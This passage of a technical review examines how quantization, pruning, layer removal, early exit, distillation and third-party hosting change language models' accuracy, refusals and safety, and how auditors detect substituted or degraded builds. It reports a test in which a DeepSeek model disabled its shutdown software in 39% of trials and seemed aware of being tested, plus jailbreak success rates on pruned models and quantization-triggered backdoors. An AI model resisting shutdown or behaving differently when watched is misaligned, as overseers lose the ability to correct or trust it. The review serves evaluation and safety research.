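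*ProCerDCL* (2026) also offers a probabilistic certificate that random changes to an input will rarely alter the decision. It compared 32-bit networks with simulated INT8 copies on 400 inputs. Two inputs received no verdict because quantization alone had changed the decision. For the others, the certified distance was typically several times the distance a deliberate attack needed. This is possible because an attacker looks for the few directions that cause an error, which random changes seldom hit. Such a certificate is therefore useful against noise but does not rule out adversarial examples within the certified distance.

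## Pruning, layer removal and distillation

The margin model and the verified bounds describe a build that keeps all the original weights, with a small error in each. Other forms of compression depart further from the original. Pruning sets some weights to zero but can leave the rest exact, layer removal deletes whole steps of the computation, early exit skips them while the model runs, and distillation produces a separate model.

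The four weights in the INT4 example were 0.70, −0.21, 0.06 and 0.33. Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero, so pruning half of these leaves 0.70, 0, 0 and 0.33, with errors of +0.21 and −0.06. The overall error (the square root of the summed squares) is about 0.22, compared with 0.05 for rounding to 4 bits. Wanda, a popular alternative, multiplies the size of each weight by the size of its inputs and removes the weights with the smallest products. If the inputs to the third weight were ten times as large as the others, Wanda would keep 0.70 and 0.06 and remove −0.21 and 0.33.

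Pruning that sets scattered weights to zero does not save memory by itself. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) notes that GGUF and other standard formats store a zero like any other number, so the file stays the same size.

### Losses that average accuracy hides

The first study to look at how compression affects individual classes and images, to its authors' knowledge, was by Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* They trained 30 image classifiers at each of several pruning levels, removing weights gradually during training, and also quantized finished classifiers. For each image, they compared the label that most of the compressed networks chose with the one that most of the originals chose. These are the results on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes:

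| Version | Accuracy | Classes that changed significantly, relative to the average | Images whose usual label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.7% | – | – |
| 16-bit floating point | 76.7% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit fixed point | 76.5% | 119 | 2,093 |
| 30% pruned | 76.5% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.0% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |

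Pruning half the weights lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points, but accuracy on 170 classes rose or fell significantly compared with the average. The average loss was much larger than the average gain, so the losses were concentrated in a small group of classes.

The 16-bit networks can serve as a baseline because they show little effect beyond chance. With 1,000 tests at the 5% level, about 50 classes would appear to change by chance, which is close to the 58 for the 16-bit networks and the 68 for light pruning. The 16-bit networks also changed the usual label of nearly as many images as 50% pruning did, so many of those changes probably reflect differences between separately trained networks. The effect of pruning on images is clearer at 70% and 90%.

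The images whose labels changed were also hard for the original model, which classified about 40% of them correctly, compared with 77% of all images. When Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe 1,230 images, the participants judged that 44% of the changed images required telling apart very similar classes, compared with 9% of the others, and that 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9%. Hooker and colleagues conclude that pruning mainly harms accuracy on infrequent examples. The evidence for this comes from a set of celebrity portraits, in which the affected images more often had uncommon attributes. The human study shows that the images are ambiguous rather than rare, which the margin model would also predict.

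Pruning also made the networks more sensitive to poor image quality. At 90% pruning, accuracy was 40% lower than the original network's on images with one kind of noise, but only 8% lower on images with altered brightness. The original network's average accuracy is therefore a reasonable estimate of a moderately pruned classifier's average accuracy on similar images, but not of its accuracy on a particular class or on degraded images.

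### Refusal in pruned language models

Chhabra and Khalili cite Hong and colleagues' audit as finding that quantized models were much safer than pruned ones. To investigate why, they removed half the weights of two Llama chat models. The pruning method Wanda needs sample text to measure the inputs to the weights, so they tried both ordinary instructions and harmful requests paired with refusals. They gave each model 100 AdvBench requests and counted every reply without a known refusal phrase as a successful attack.

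| Model and pruning method | Similarity to original refusal direction | Successful attacks, plain request without chat template | Successful attacks, adversarial suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, original | 1 | 16% | 9% |
| Wanda, refusals as sample | 0.35 | 17% | 13% |
| Wanda, ordinary instructions | 0.54 | 17% | 24% |
| Magnitude | 0.34 | 60% | 35% |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 1 | 1% | 1% |
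| Wanda, refusals as sample | 0.73 | 1% | 4% |
| Wanda, ordinary instructions | 0.90 | 4% | 13% |

In four of the five pruned models, the most effective refusal direction came from a different layer or token than in the original model, unlike in the quantized models.

The results only partly support Chhabra and Khalili's argument that this shift makes pruned models less safe. Magnitude pruning and Wanda with refusals changed Llama-2's refusal direction by almost the same amount, but the magnitude-pruned model answered 60% of the plain requests and the Wanda model answered 17%. In Llama-3, the direction changed least in the model pruned with ordinary instructions, and the direction's source did not move, but suffix attacks succeeded more often on that model than on the other Llama-3 models. Some of the low similarities may also come from comparing directions at different tokens, which can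 differ even in an unpruned model. In all the pruned models tested, removing the new direction still weakened refusal and adding it still caused refusal.

The 60% figure may be too high because a phrase detector can count incoherent text as compliance, and the magnitude-pruned model also did worse than the Wanda models on general tests. Chhabra and Khalili tried to repair refusals by strengthening the original refusal direction in the weights of one layer. In the magnitude-pruned model, this cut the success rate of plain requests by a fifth, to about 48%, still three times the original model's rate.

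Safety also depends on the share of weights removed. In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Wanda pruning of LLaVA, an image-and-text model, changed safety sharply between 30% and 50% sparsity. At 50%, the model complied less often because many more of its replies were incoherent. An NF4 build coherently refused 33.9% of harmful requests and responded incoherently to only 1.9%. Small models may lose refusals at lower sparsity. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) reports a refusal erosion rate of 9% for Llama-3.2-1B after magnitude pruning removed 10% of its weights, and 14% after it removed 20%.

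Tests of general quality are again a poor substitute for safety tests. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* compared pruning methods and found that Wanda preserved perplexity best and safety worst. The paper suggests that Wanda keeps the weights needed for general text and may discard those that matter mainly for safety.

### How many weights safety depends on

This explanation requires safety to depend on weights that contribute little to other tasks. Chhabra and Khalili cite Wei and colleagues (2024) as finding that only a small share of a language model is related to safety. Pruning could then remove much of the safety behaviour while leaving general ability almost intact, whereas rounding would keep the safety-related weights with a small error.

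*Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) offers further evidence that refusal is concentrated in certain parts of a model. The researchers copied weights from safety-trained models into versions without that training. Refusal transferred mainly with the feed-forward layers, not with attention, and copying selected feed-forward blocks worked better than copying all of them. The blocks therefore interact, so testing the removal of one block at a time may not predict the effect of removing several.

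However, the LLaVA study found that safety was spread across the model. At 50% sparsity, the genuine refusal rate was 32.5% after removing 30 components identified as critical for safety and 32.6% after removing random ones. LLaVA complied with many harmful requests even before compression, so it may be a poor test of whether thorough safety training concentrates refusal in a few components.

Pruning can also make a model safer if it targets the right weights. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) removed weights linked to unsafe replies and significantly reduced the rate of such replies, which was 22.8% before pruning. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) used similar pruning to study where harmful output comes from. As harmful output fell, refusals rose in models with safety training but fell in models without it. The percentage of weights removed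 is therefore not enough to predict whether pruning will make a model safer or less safe.

### Removing layers

A language model passes its internal state through a stack of layers, so deleting one layer gives the next a state it was not trained on. Khan and Tiwari deleted layers from Laya, the 28-layer model that chooses among named options, without retraining it. "Top" layers are those nearest the output.

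| Compressed copy | Flips, familiar questions | Flips, public benchmarks | Average total variation | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 4.3% | 21.4% | 0.06 | 5.4% |
| Top 4 layers removed | 0.5% | 3.8% | 0.10 | 6.1% |
| Top 6 layers removed | 0.9% | 9.1% | 0.44 | 39.2% |
| Top 8 layers removed | 2.5% | 24.2% | 0.61 | 55.5% |

The last two columns cover the familiar questions plus a set with new option names. The original's calibration error on them was about 5.9%.

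Removing six layers produced about seven times as much total variation as 4-bit rounding but far fewer flips. On familiar questions, the median ratio of flips to total variation was 0.92 for rounding and 0.07 for layer removal.

Deletion mostly shrank the gaps between the model's scores. If one of two options scores 4 points higher than the other, its probability is 98%. Dividing both scores by ten reduces the gap to 0.4 and the probability to 60%. The total variation distance between the original and new probabilities is 0.38, but the same option still ranks first. Rounding instead moves each score up or down separately, which reverses close decisions.

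Choosing which layers to remove by their effect on probabilities can change more decisions than simply removing the top layers. Khan and Tiwari tried a search that repeatedly deleted whichever layer changed the probabilities least. After eight deletions, the average total variation was 0.21, about a third of that from removing the top eight layers. But the search changed 10.9% of decisions, while removing the top eight layers changed only 2.4%.

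Flattened scores are easy to correct by dividing them all by one constant, the temperature, which changes the probabilities but not the choices. For the model without its top six layers, a temperature of 0.24, chosen using labelled answers, reduced the calibration error from 39.2% to 2.8%. Choosing the temperature to match the original model's probabilities, without labelled answers, reduced the error to 3.6%. The correction was less reliable on the questions with new option names, where the error was 14.8% with labels and 7.1% without, compared with 7.5% for the original model. After the removal of 12 layers, no temperature could bring the error below about 28%, because many of the choices had changed.

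The effect also depends on how many layers are deleted and where they are. Deleting only the first layer changed 70% of decisions. Deleting the top six layers changed 3.7% of decisions in Laya and 21.4% in a similar model built on a different network. At a file size of 600 MiB, the best rounded copy changed 1.5% of decisions, while the best copy with deleted layers changed 11.9%. These were small models that choose among options, so the results may not hold for models that write text.

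With early exit, the number of layers a model runs depends on the input. Khan and Tiwari let Laya stop after 20 layers if its temperature-scaled confidence was high enough. On familiar questions, Laya used 20.4 layers on average, and exiting early changed 0.8% of its decisions. On the public benchmarks, its confidence was seldom high enough, so it used 26.3 layers on average and almost no decisions changed. A test of such a model therefore applies only to the exit rule and threshold that the evaluator used.

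### Early exit in a vision-language model

Exiting the image encoder early can weaken refusal even when the language model keeps all its layers. *Layer-wise Alignment* (Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues, 2024) studied LLaVA-1.5, in which a 24-layer image encoder turns a picture into numbers for a 32-layer language model. The language model normally receives the output of the encoder's second-to-last layer, but the researchers gave it the output of other layers instead.

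The main test combined ten harmful requests with ten harmless pictures. A safety classifier labelled the replies, and a separate test measured how accurately the model answered ordinary questions about pictures.

| Encoder layer used | Unsafe replies | Unsafe replies after retraining | Accuracy on picture questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 75.4% | 45.2% | 24.8% |
| 9–16 | 70.0% | 47.5% | 47.3% |
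| 17–24 | 48.5% | 21.3% | 74.1% |

Developers train the language model on the encoder's usual output, so Bachu and colleagues argue that safety training does not cover output from earlier layers. Exits in the first eight layers produced the most unsafe replies, but they also made the model much worse at understanding pictures, so operators have little reason to use them. The classifier also counted as unsafe some replies that claimed the model could build a bomb but gave no instructions. The results are averages for groups of layers, and the last group includes the normal exit, so they do not show exactly how much moving the exit increased harm.

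The researchers retrained the language model by rewarding safe replies while it received output from the chosen layer. TechRadar's *Researchers find a way to address the problem of AI forgetting* says that the retrained model consistently refused, and describes the layers as part of the model without mentioning the image encoder. In the paper, however, 38% of replies were still unsafe on average in the main test, and 10.5% and 42.4% in two others. The study shows that changing one component can weaken refusal in another, but it did not test removing layers from a language model.

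### Whether a student inherits its teacher's behaviour

A common loss for training a student to imitate the original model, its teacher, is

*L* = (1 − α) × (error on the reference answer) + α × KL(teacher, student).

The first term of the distillation loss trains the student to predict the next token of a reference answer, and the second trains it to match the teacher's probabilities for that token. Neither term requires the student to behave like the teacher on prompts unlike those in the training data.

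Khan and Tiwari tested a 16-layer student made by removing 12 of Laya's layers and training the rest to match the original's probabilities. On familiar questions, training raised accuracy from 54.6% to 87.4%, close to the original's 88.0%, and cut the share of decisions that differed from the original's from 44.0% to 8.6%. On the public benchmarks, 45.0% of decisions still differed after training. The student was also poorly calibrated, with an error of 31.9%, but temperature scaling reduced this to 1.9%.

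Even harmless training data can weaken refusal. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) started with students that already refused harmful requests and distilled larger models from the same families into them, using ordinary instructions. They trained with or without the chat template but always tested with it. The table gives the rate of successful attacks:

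| Student and test | Before distillation | Trained without template | Trained with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data with the template raised Qwen's rate to 31.9%, so imitating a teacher may not be the main cause of its loss.

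Budathoki and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to the student's template, but their results for Llama suggest that it depends on both templates. The HarmBench rate was 13.4% when only the student used the chat template and 11.4% when only the teacher did. Large losses occurred only when both used the same format. A student may learn less from a teacher that is given a differently formatted prompt, and so keep more of its earlier refusals. The experiment compares students with the same models before distillation, so it does not show whether they inherited their teachers' refusal behaviour.

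Two other papers suggest that it is hard to predict which traits a student model will inherit from its teacher. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the researchers made a teacher refuse nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but the student trained on it did not refuse them excessively. Conversely, *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) describes a 2025 finding, called subliminal learning, that a student can acquire a teacher's traits from data unrelated to them. Inspecting the training data may therefore not reveal what the student will learn. The same paper notes that evaluations of distilled models usually check task skills, not whether safety traits have transferred.

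None of these distillation experiments measured social bias, so they don't show whether a teacher's bias results apply to its student. The teacher's results can help an evaluator decide what to test, but the student needs its own tests of refusal, bias and calibration, including on prompts unlike its training data. If the student was already a chat model before distillation, comparing it with that earlier version as well as with the teacher can show whether distillation removed safeguards.

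## Models as they are shipped and served

In most of these experiments, researchers made the compressed copy themselves and ran it beside the original on hardware they controlled. Users usually receive a build that someone else made and configured, and they may not know how many bits it uses.

### How builds reach users

Some developers publish compressed builds of their own models. Google has released Gemma 4 models in Q4_0 after quantization-aware training, and Meta offers an FP8 version of Llama 4 Maverick. The developer can test such a build before release, and everyone who downloads it gets the same weights. Model hubs such as Hugging Face also host third-party builds, whose makers may not have tested them.

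Many users send requests to a hosting company instead of downloading a model, and the company chooses the build, software and settings. OpenRouter, a marketplace for such services, lists competing hosts for the same open model. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) audited 96 endpoints there, where each endpoint is one host's service for one model. Hosts declared 16-bit precision for 12 endpoints, 8-bit for 39 and 4-bit for 14, and stated no precision for the other 31.

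Hosts have a reason to use fewer bits, because a smaller or quantized model costs less to run and starts replying sooner (*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, 2025). Using fewer bits can distort evaluations that rely on hosted models. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website where people compare different models' replies in French. It warns that some hosts may serve builds at 8 bits or fewer without saying so, so a model could lose votes there because of its host's build.

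### One model on many hosts

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, sent the same 150 GSM8K, 150 MMLU and 100 HumanEval questions to competing hosts of six open models. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among hosts for four of these models.

| Model | GSM8K (school maths) | MMLU (knowledge) | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 56–96% | 78–84% | 63–84% |
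| Llama-3.1-8B | 76–85% | 64–68% | 59–70% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94–96% | 85–91% | 91–92% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95–97% | 77–84% | 85–89% |

Chance could produce most of these ranges, because the standard error on 150 questions is about three points at 80% accuracy. It can't explain the two widest, which both come from one host of Llama-3.3-70B. That host scored 56% on GSM8K and 63% on HumanEval, but its 78% on MMLU was within a few points of the other hosts' scores. It charged $1.27 per million tokens, while the cheapest host charged $0.21 and scored 96% on GSM8K. Across all models and tests, the median correlation between price and accuracy was only 0.05.

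He and colleagues list quantization as one of several possible causes but do not identify the actual one. Ordinary 4-bit rounding is unlikely to explain a 40-point loss, since Kurtić and colleagues found losses of about one point or less in a well-made 4-bit build of a Llama model of the same size. A limit on reply length could produce this pattern, because maths solutions need many more tokens than multiple-choice answers. In one of their own early runs, He and colleagues set the token limit too low, which cut off a strong model's reasoning and made the model look severely degraded.

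Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, also reports in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* that Kimi K2 performs inconsistently from one host to another. Its K2-Vendor-Verifier program checks how a host's copy of the model uses software tools. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* documentation, the program sends the host a fixed set of conversations and compares each reply with the one from Moonshot's own service. It checks whether the model called a tool and what it sent to that tool.

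Wrong sampling settings, rather than reduced precision, caused a significant share of the anomalies that users reported, according to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, which introduces a broader set of tests released with Kimi K2.6. Moonshot's own service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 when the model reasons before answering. Outdated chat templates can also cause problems, and vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* advises hosts to use copies of Kimi K2 with updated templates. Moonshot says differences between its own service and other hosts are widespread even after allowing for wrong settings, but it gives no figure for how many come from quantization.

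The broader set includes AIME 2025, whose problems require long solutions. Moonshot chose it because long outputs reveal quantization damage and key-value cache errors that don't show up in short benchmarks. Experiments on quantized reasoning models support that choice.

### Checking which model a host serves

A host might also serve a different model from the one it names. Parikh tests for this with 96 short requests for one-word answers, such as "Name a smell". Models often give the same answers, but each also repeats some unusual ones. Parikh recorded eight answers to each request from 94 models, then calculated which of these models was most likely to have given an endpoint's answers.

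Parikh adds 0.1 to every count, so that an answer a model has not yet given still has a small probability. If model A answered "petrichor" in two of its eight trials and model B never did, one "petrichor" from an endpoint makes A 2.1/0.1, or 21, times as likely as B. Each further answer multiplies this ratio by another factor. With 40 answers, the method picked the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of trials.

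On OpenRouter, 92 of the 96 endpoints matched the model they claimed to serve. One exception was advertised as Llama 4 Maverick in FP8, but its answers matched those of Google's Gemma 4. It also called itself Gemma 4 in two of three replies, and its billed token counts matched Gemma 4's exactly. The host replied that it was serving Meta's official FP8 release, and the endpoint later disappeared from OpenRouter. Another exception behaved like Kimi K2.5 with its reasoning turned off. Parikh could not determine what the other two were serving.

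A match does not reveal the precision. A quantized copy usually still resembles its own original more than any other model, and 13 of the 14 endpoints that declared 4 bits matched the model they claimed. Parikh's second test is more sensitive. It compares an endpoint's answers with the pooled answers of the same model's other hosts, which was possible for 95 endpoints. Sorting its results by declared precision gives the following counts:

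| Declared precision | Endpoints | Significantly different from other hosts |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 12 | 0 |
| 8-bit | 38 | 9 |
| 4-bit | 14 | 2 |
| Not stated | 31 | 11 |

If rounding caused most of the differences, the 4-bit endpoints should have differed most often, but they differed less often than the 8-bit ones. The counts are small and the labels may be wrong, so this is only weak evidence against rounding as the main cause. Other settings clearly varied. Of the 15 endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 11 reasoned before nearly every answer, three never did, and one did 38% of the time.

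Hosts can also add text before a user's message. Of the 95 endpoints, 19 billed for more input tokens than other hosts did for the same message, and 15 of those 19 still matched the claimed model. Hidden instructions could change how often a model refuses, even if the weights are exactly those of the claimed model.

These differences make it hard to detect quantization from outside. Model Equality Testing, an established method, compares samples of an endpoint's replies with samples from the original weights. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) describes it as a way to catch hosts that quantize, watermark or fine-tune a model. Parikh reports that it found different output distributions at 11 of 31 Llama endpoints. Parikh also reports that, in a later study, it rejected genuine models 67% of the time when the host had added a system prompt. The rank-based uniformity test,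 which its developers had tried on a 4-bit build of Gemma-2-9B, did so 53% of the time.

*API-TAIL* (2026) proposes a test that tolerates such differences. The auditor runs the claimed model locally and measures how surprising each of the endpoint's replies is to it. For each reply, the score is

*z* = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation,

where a token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability. The auditor first adjusts the temperature in the calculation until the scores centre on zero, which removes much of the effect of the host's settings. The test then counts replies with a score above 3. A host that secretly answers some requests with another model should produce too many of them.

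When a host replaced 10% of its replies, the test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, using 200 requests that cost less than $0.16. But the test treats BF16, FP16 and FP8 as equally legitimate, so an endpoint that passes may still be running an 8-bit build.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that quantized and full-precision models generally scored too similarly on ordinary benchmarks for an auditor to tell them apart with a limited number of queries.

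### Anthropic's serving faults

Users of a closed model can receive something different from what the developer tested, even though the developer controls both the weights and its own servers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that lowered the quality of Claude's replies in August and September 2025. One sent requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for longer inputs, affecting 0.8% of that model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Another occasionally made models insert Thai or Chinese characters into English replies.

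The third fault arose from an attempt to fix a mismatch in numerical precision. Claude calculates the probabilities of the next token in BF16, but the software that prepared the model for Google's TPU chips converted some steps to 32 bits. Different steps could then give different results for which token was most probable, and that token was sometimes missing from the options.

As a simplified example, suppose the top token's probability is 0.3306, which BF16 rounds to 0.3301. If one step finds the highest probability in 32 bits and the next keeps only tokens whose BF16 probability is at least that high, the second step discards the top token because 0.3301 is less than 0.3306.

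In August 2025, Anthropic's engineers corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround they had used since December 2024. This exposed another bug, in which a fast method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The engineers replaced it with an exact method and moved some calculations to 32 bits.

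None of the three faults involved quantizing the weights, and Anthropic states that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. Its evaluations missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The 4-bit agents that Jang and colleagues tested did too. Anthropic now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, because tests before release can't detect faults that a later software update introduces.

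### Models released in low precision

Some models are originally released in low precision. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b with most of its weights in MXFP4, and Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking with INT4 weights. The practice has continued with Kimi K2.5. In Parikh's audit, two of the five endpoints for that model were declared as INT4, and the other three had no stated precision. When a developer runs its published evaluations on the format it ships, the scores apply directly to the downloaded file, and any higher-precision copy is untested.

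Converting such a file to 16 bits does not recover the precision that rounding removed. In the earlier MXFP4 example, the weight 0.70 became 0.75. BF16 can represent 0.75 exactly, so a 16-bit copy made from the released file also contains 0.75. The two versions have the same weights, but their replies may differ slightly because the software does the arithmetic differently. Converting the file to another 4-bit format can add a second rounding error.

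The developer may also have the unrounded weights from training. In quantization-aware training, the model might round a weight stored as 0.33 to 0.30 whenever it computes a reply, so training adjusts the other weights to work with 0.30. If the developer later released the unrounded weights, the model would use 0.33 instead. It might perform equally well, but the published scores would not show that.

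An endpoint's precision label can be misleading. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 endpoints for gpt-oss-120b, using one labelled BF16 as a "full-precision" reference. Six endpoints labelled FP8 or Turbo scored 5.5 points lower than the reference on MATH-500 and 9.0 points lower on AIME 2025. *Token Arena* attributes such losses to quantization. But the released weights are mostly in a 4-bit format, MXFP4, so the BF16 endpoints were probably serving copies converted from it. FP8 can represent every MXFP4 element value exactly, so storing the weights in FP8 need not change them much. Rounding the activations, or other changes made for speed, may account for more of the loss.

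An official low-precision release can also behave differently from an ordinary build of the same model. Toeda's self-published study *Gemma 4 QAT Q4_0 vs PTQ Q4_K_M on an RTX 5070 Ti* compared Google's quantization-aware Q4_0 release of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model with a Q4_K_M build made by post-training quantization. On 500 prompts testing decisions such as whether to check a fact before answering, the official build was right 74.8% of the time and the ordinary one 76.0%.

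The difference was not significant (p = 0.070). That p-value and the six-answer gap imply that the two builds differed in correctness on only eight answers, and that the official build was wrong on seven of them. The wording differed far more often. In this pair and a larger one, only 23 to 32% of replies were identical between builds, although repeated runs of the same build always gave identical text. Toeda did not test the full-precision models, so we can't tell from this study which build is closer to the original.

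### Testing DeepSeek through its public service

An evaluator can avoid some of these problems by testing the service that people use. The Straits Times reports in *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* that Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 this way. The group ran 34 evaluations through DeepSeek's public interface between 4 and 25 October 2026, without special access or funding from the company.

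The model did better than earlier DeepSeek V4 systems in several safety tests. But when warned of imminent shutdown, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. This fell to 2% when it was explicitly instructed to allow shutdown. Fangcun cautions that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in normal use.

Because Fangcun used the public interface, its results include the effects of DeepSeek's own precision, software and hidden instructions. Evaluators can learn how that service behaves without knowing the precision, but they would need it to apply the 39% figure to another build, and the newspaper's account does not give it. They would also need to know which version was tested. The model came out on 17 October, so any tests before then must have used another model, perhaps the earlier versions that Fangcun compared it with.

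Fangcun says that V4.1 Flash-1017 was the most-used model on OpenRouter in the week after its release. OpenRouter can send requests for an open model to several hosts. Endpoints for the earlier V4 Flash differed in declared precision and in how often they reasoned before answering. Users who reach the new model through another host may therefore get a system that Fangcun did not test. Adding one instruction changed a result from 39% to 2%, which suggests that a host's hidden prompt could matter more than its number format.

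### Disclosure, rules and the cost of retesting

Ferrara argues that an evaluation is valid only for the exact artefact tested. He warns that rules such as the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 increasingly rely on evaluations, yet a developer can test a model at full precision and ship a build compressed several times over. He therefore wants every evaluation to state the precision and configuration tested, and wants quantized builds retested, including on long, open-ended answers in several languages.

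SB 53 requires large developers to publish a transparency report before they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A developer has to report separately on a 4-bit build only if that build counts as substantially modified. Either way, the requirement applies to the developer, so it does little about builds that other people make and upload.

Ferrara also reports that precision labels understated builds' compression by a factor of 3 to 14, but the basis for this figure is unclear. The builds of Qwen3.6-27B and Bonsai-27B in *QuantiBias* used 5.235, 2.789 and 1.128 bits per weight, which makes them about 3.1, 5.7 and 14.2 times smaller than a 16-bit original. These ratios match the reported range, but the labels would understate compression by that much only if they implied 16 bits. A label such as "4-bit" usually overstates compression slightly,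 because the file also stores scaling factors.

Someone who applies an original model's evaluation result to a compressed build should have evidence that the property in question survives that kind of compression. The stricter claim, that an evaluation is valid only for the exact artefact tested, is too strong. Changing the batch size or restarting a server can also change some answers, so few results would hold from one day to the next by that standard. Careful 8-bit builds have also kept nearly the same average accuracy as their originals in many experiments.

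Someone can prepare a model to behave well at full precision and badly once quantized, so full-precision evaluations of a model from an untrusted source may not carry over to its quantized version.

The main objection to retesting is the computing time it takes. Moonshot's full verification takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, or 240 GPU-hours. Checking 20 builds of one model would take 4,800 GPU-hours, and each new version would require the same amount again. Hobbyists who upload builds can't afford this, and a developer has little reason to pay to test files it didn't make.

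Narrower tests are much cheaper. Parikh's OpenRouter audit cost $7.20, and relabelling the replies in Kadadekar's refusal audit cost about $25. Such tests can't replace a full evaluation, but they can detect a host that serves the wrong model or a build that has stopped refusing. Ferrara's smallest proposal, naming the tested precision, costs almost nothing. Moonshot gives hosts early access to new models so they can check their systems before users arrive.
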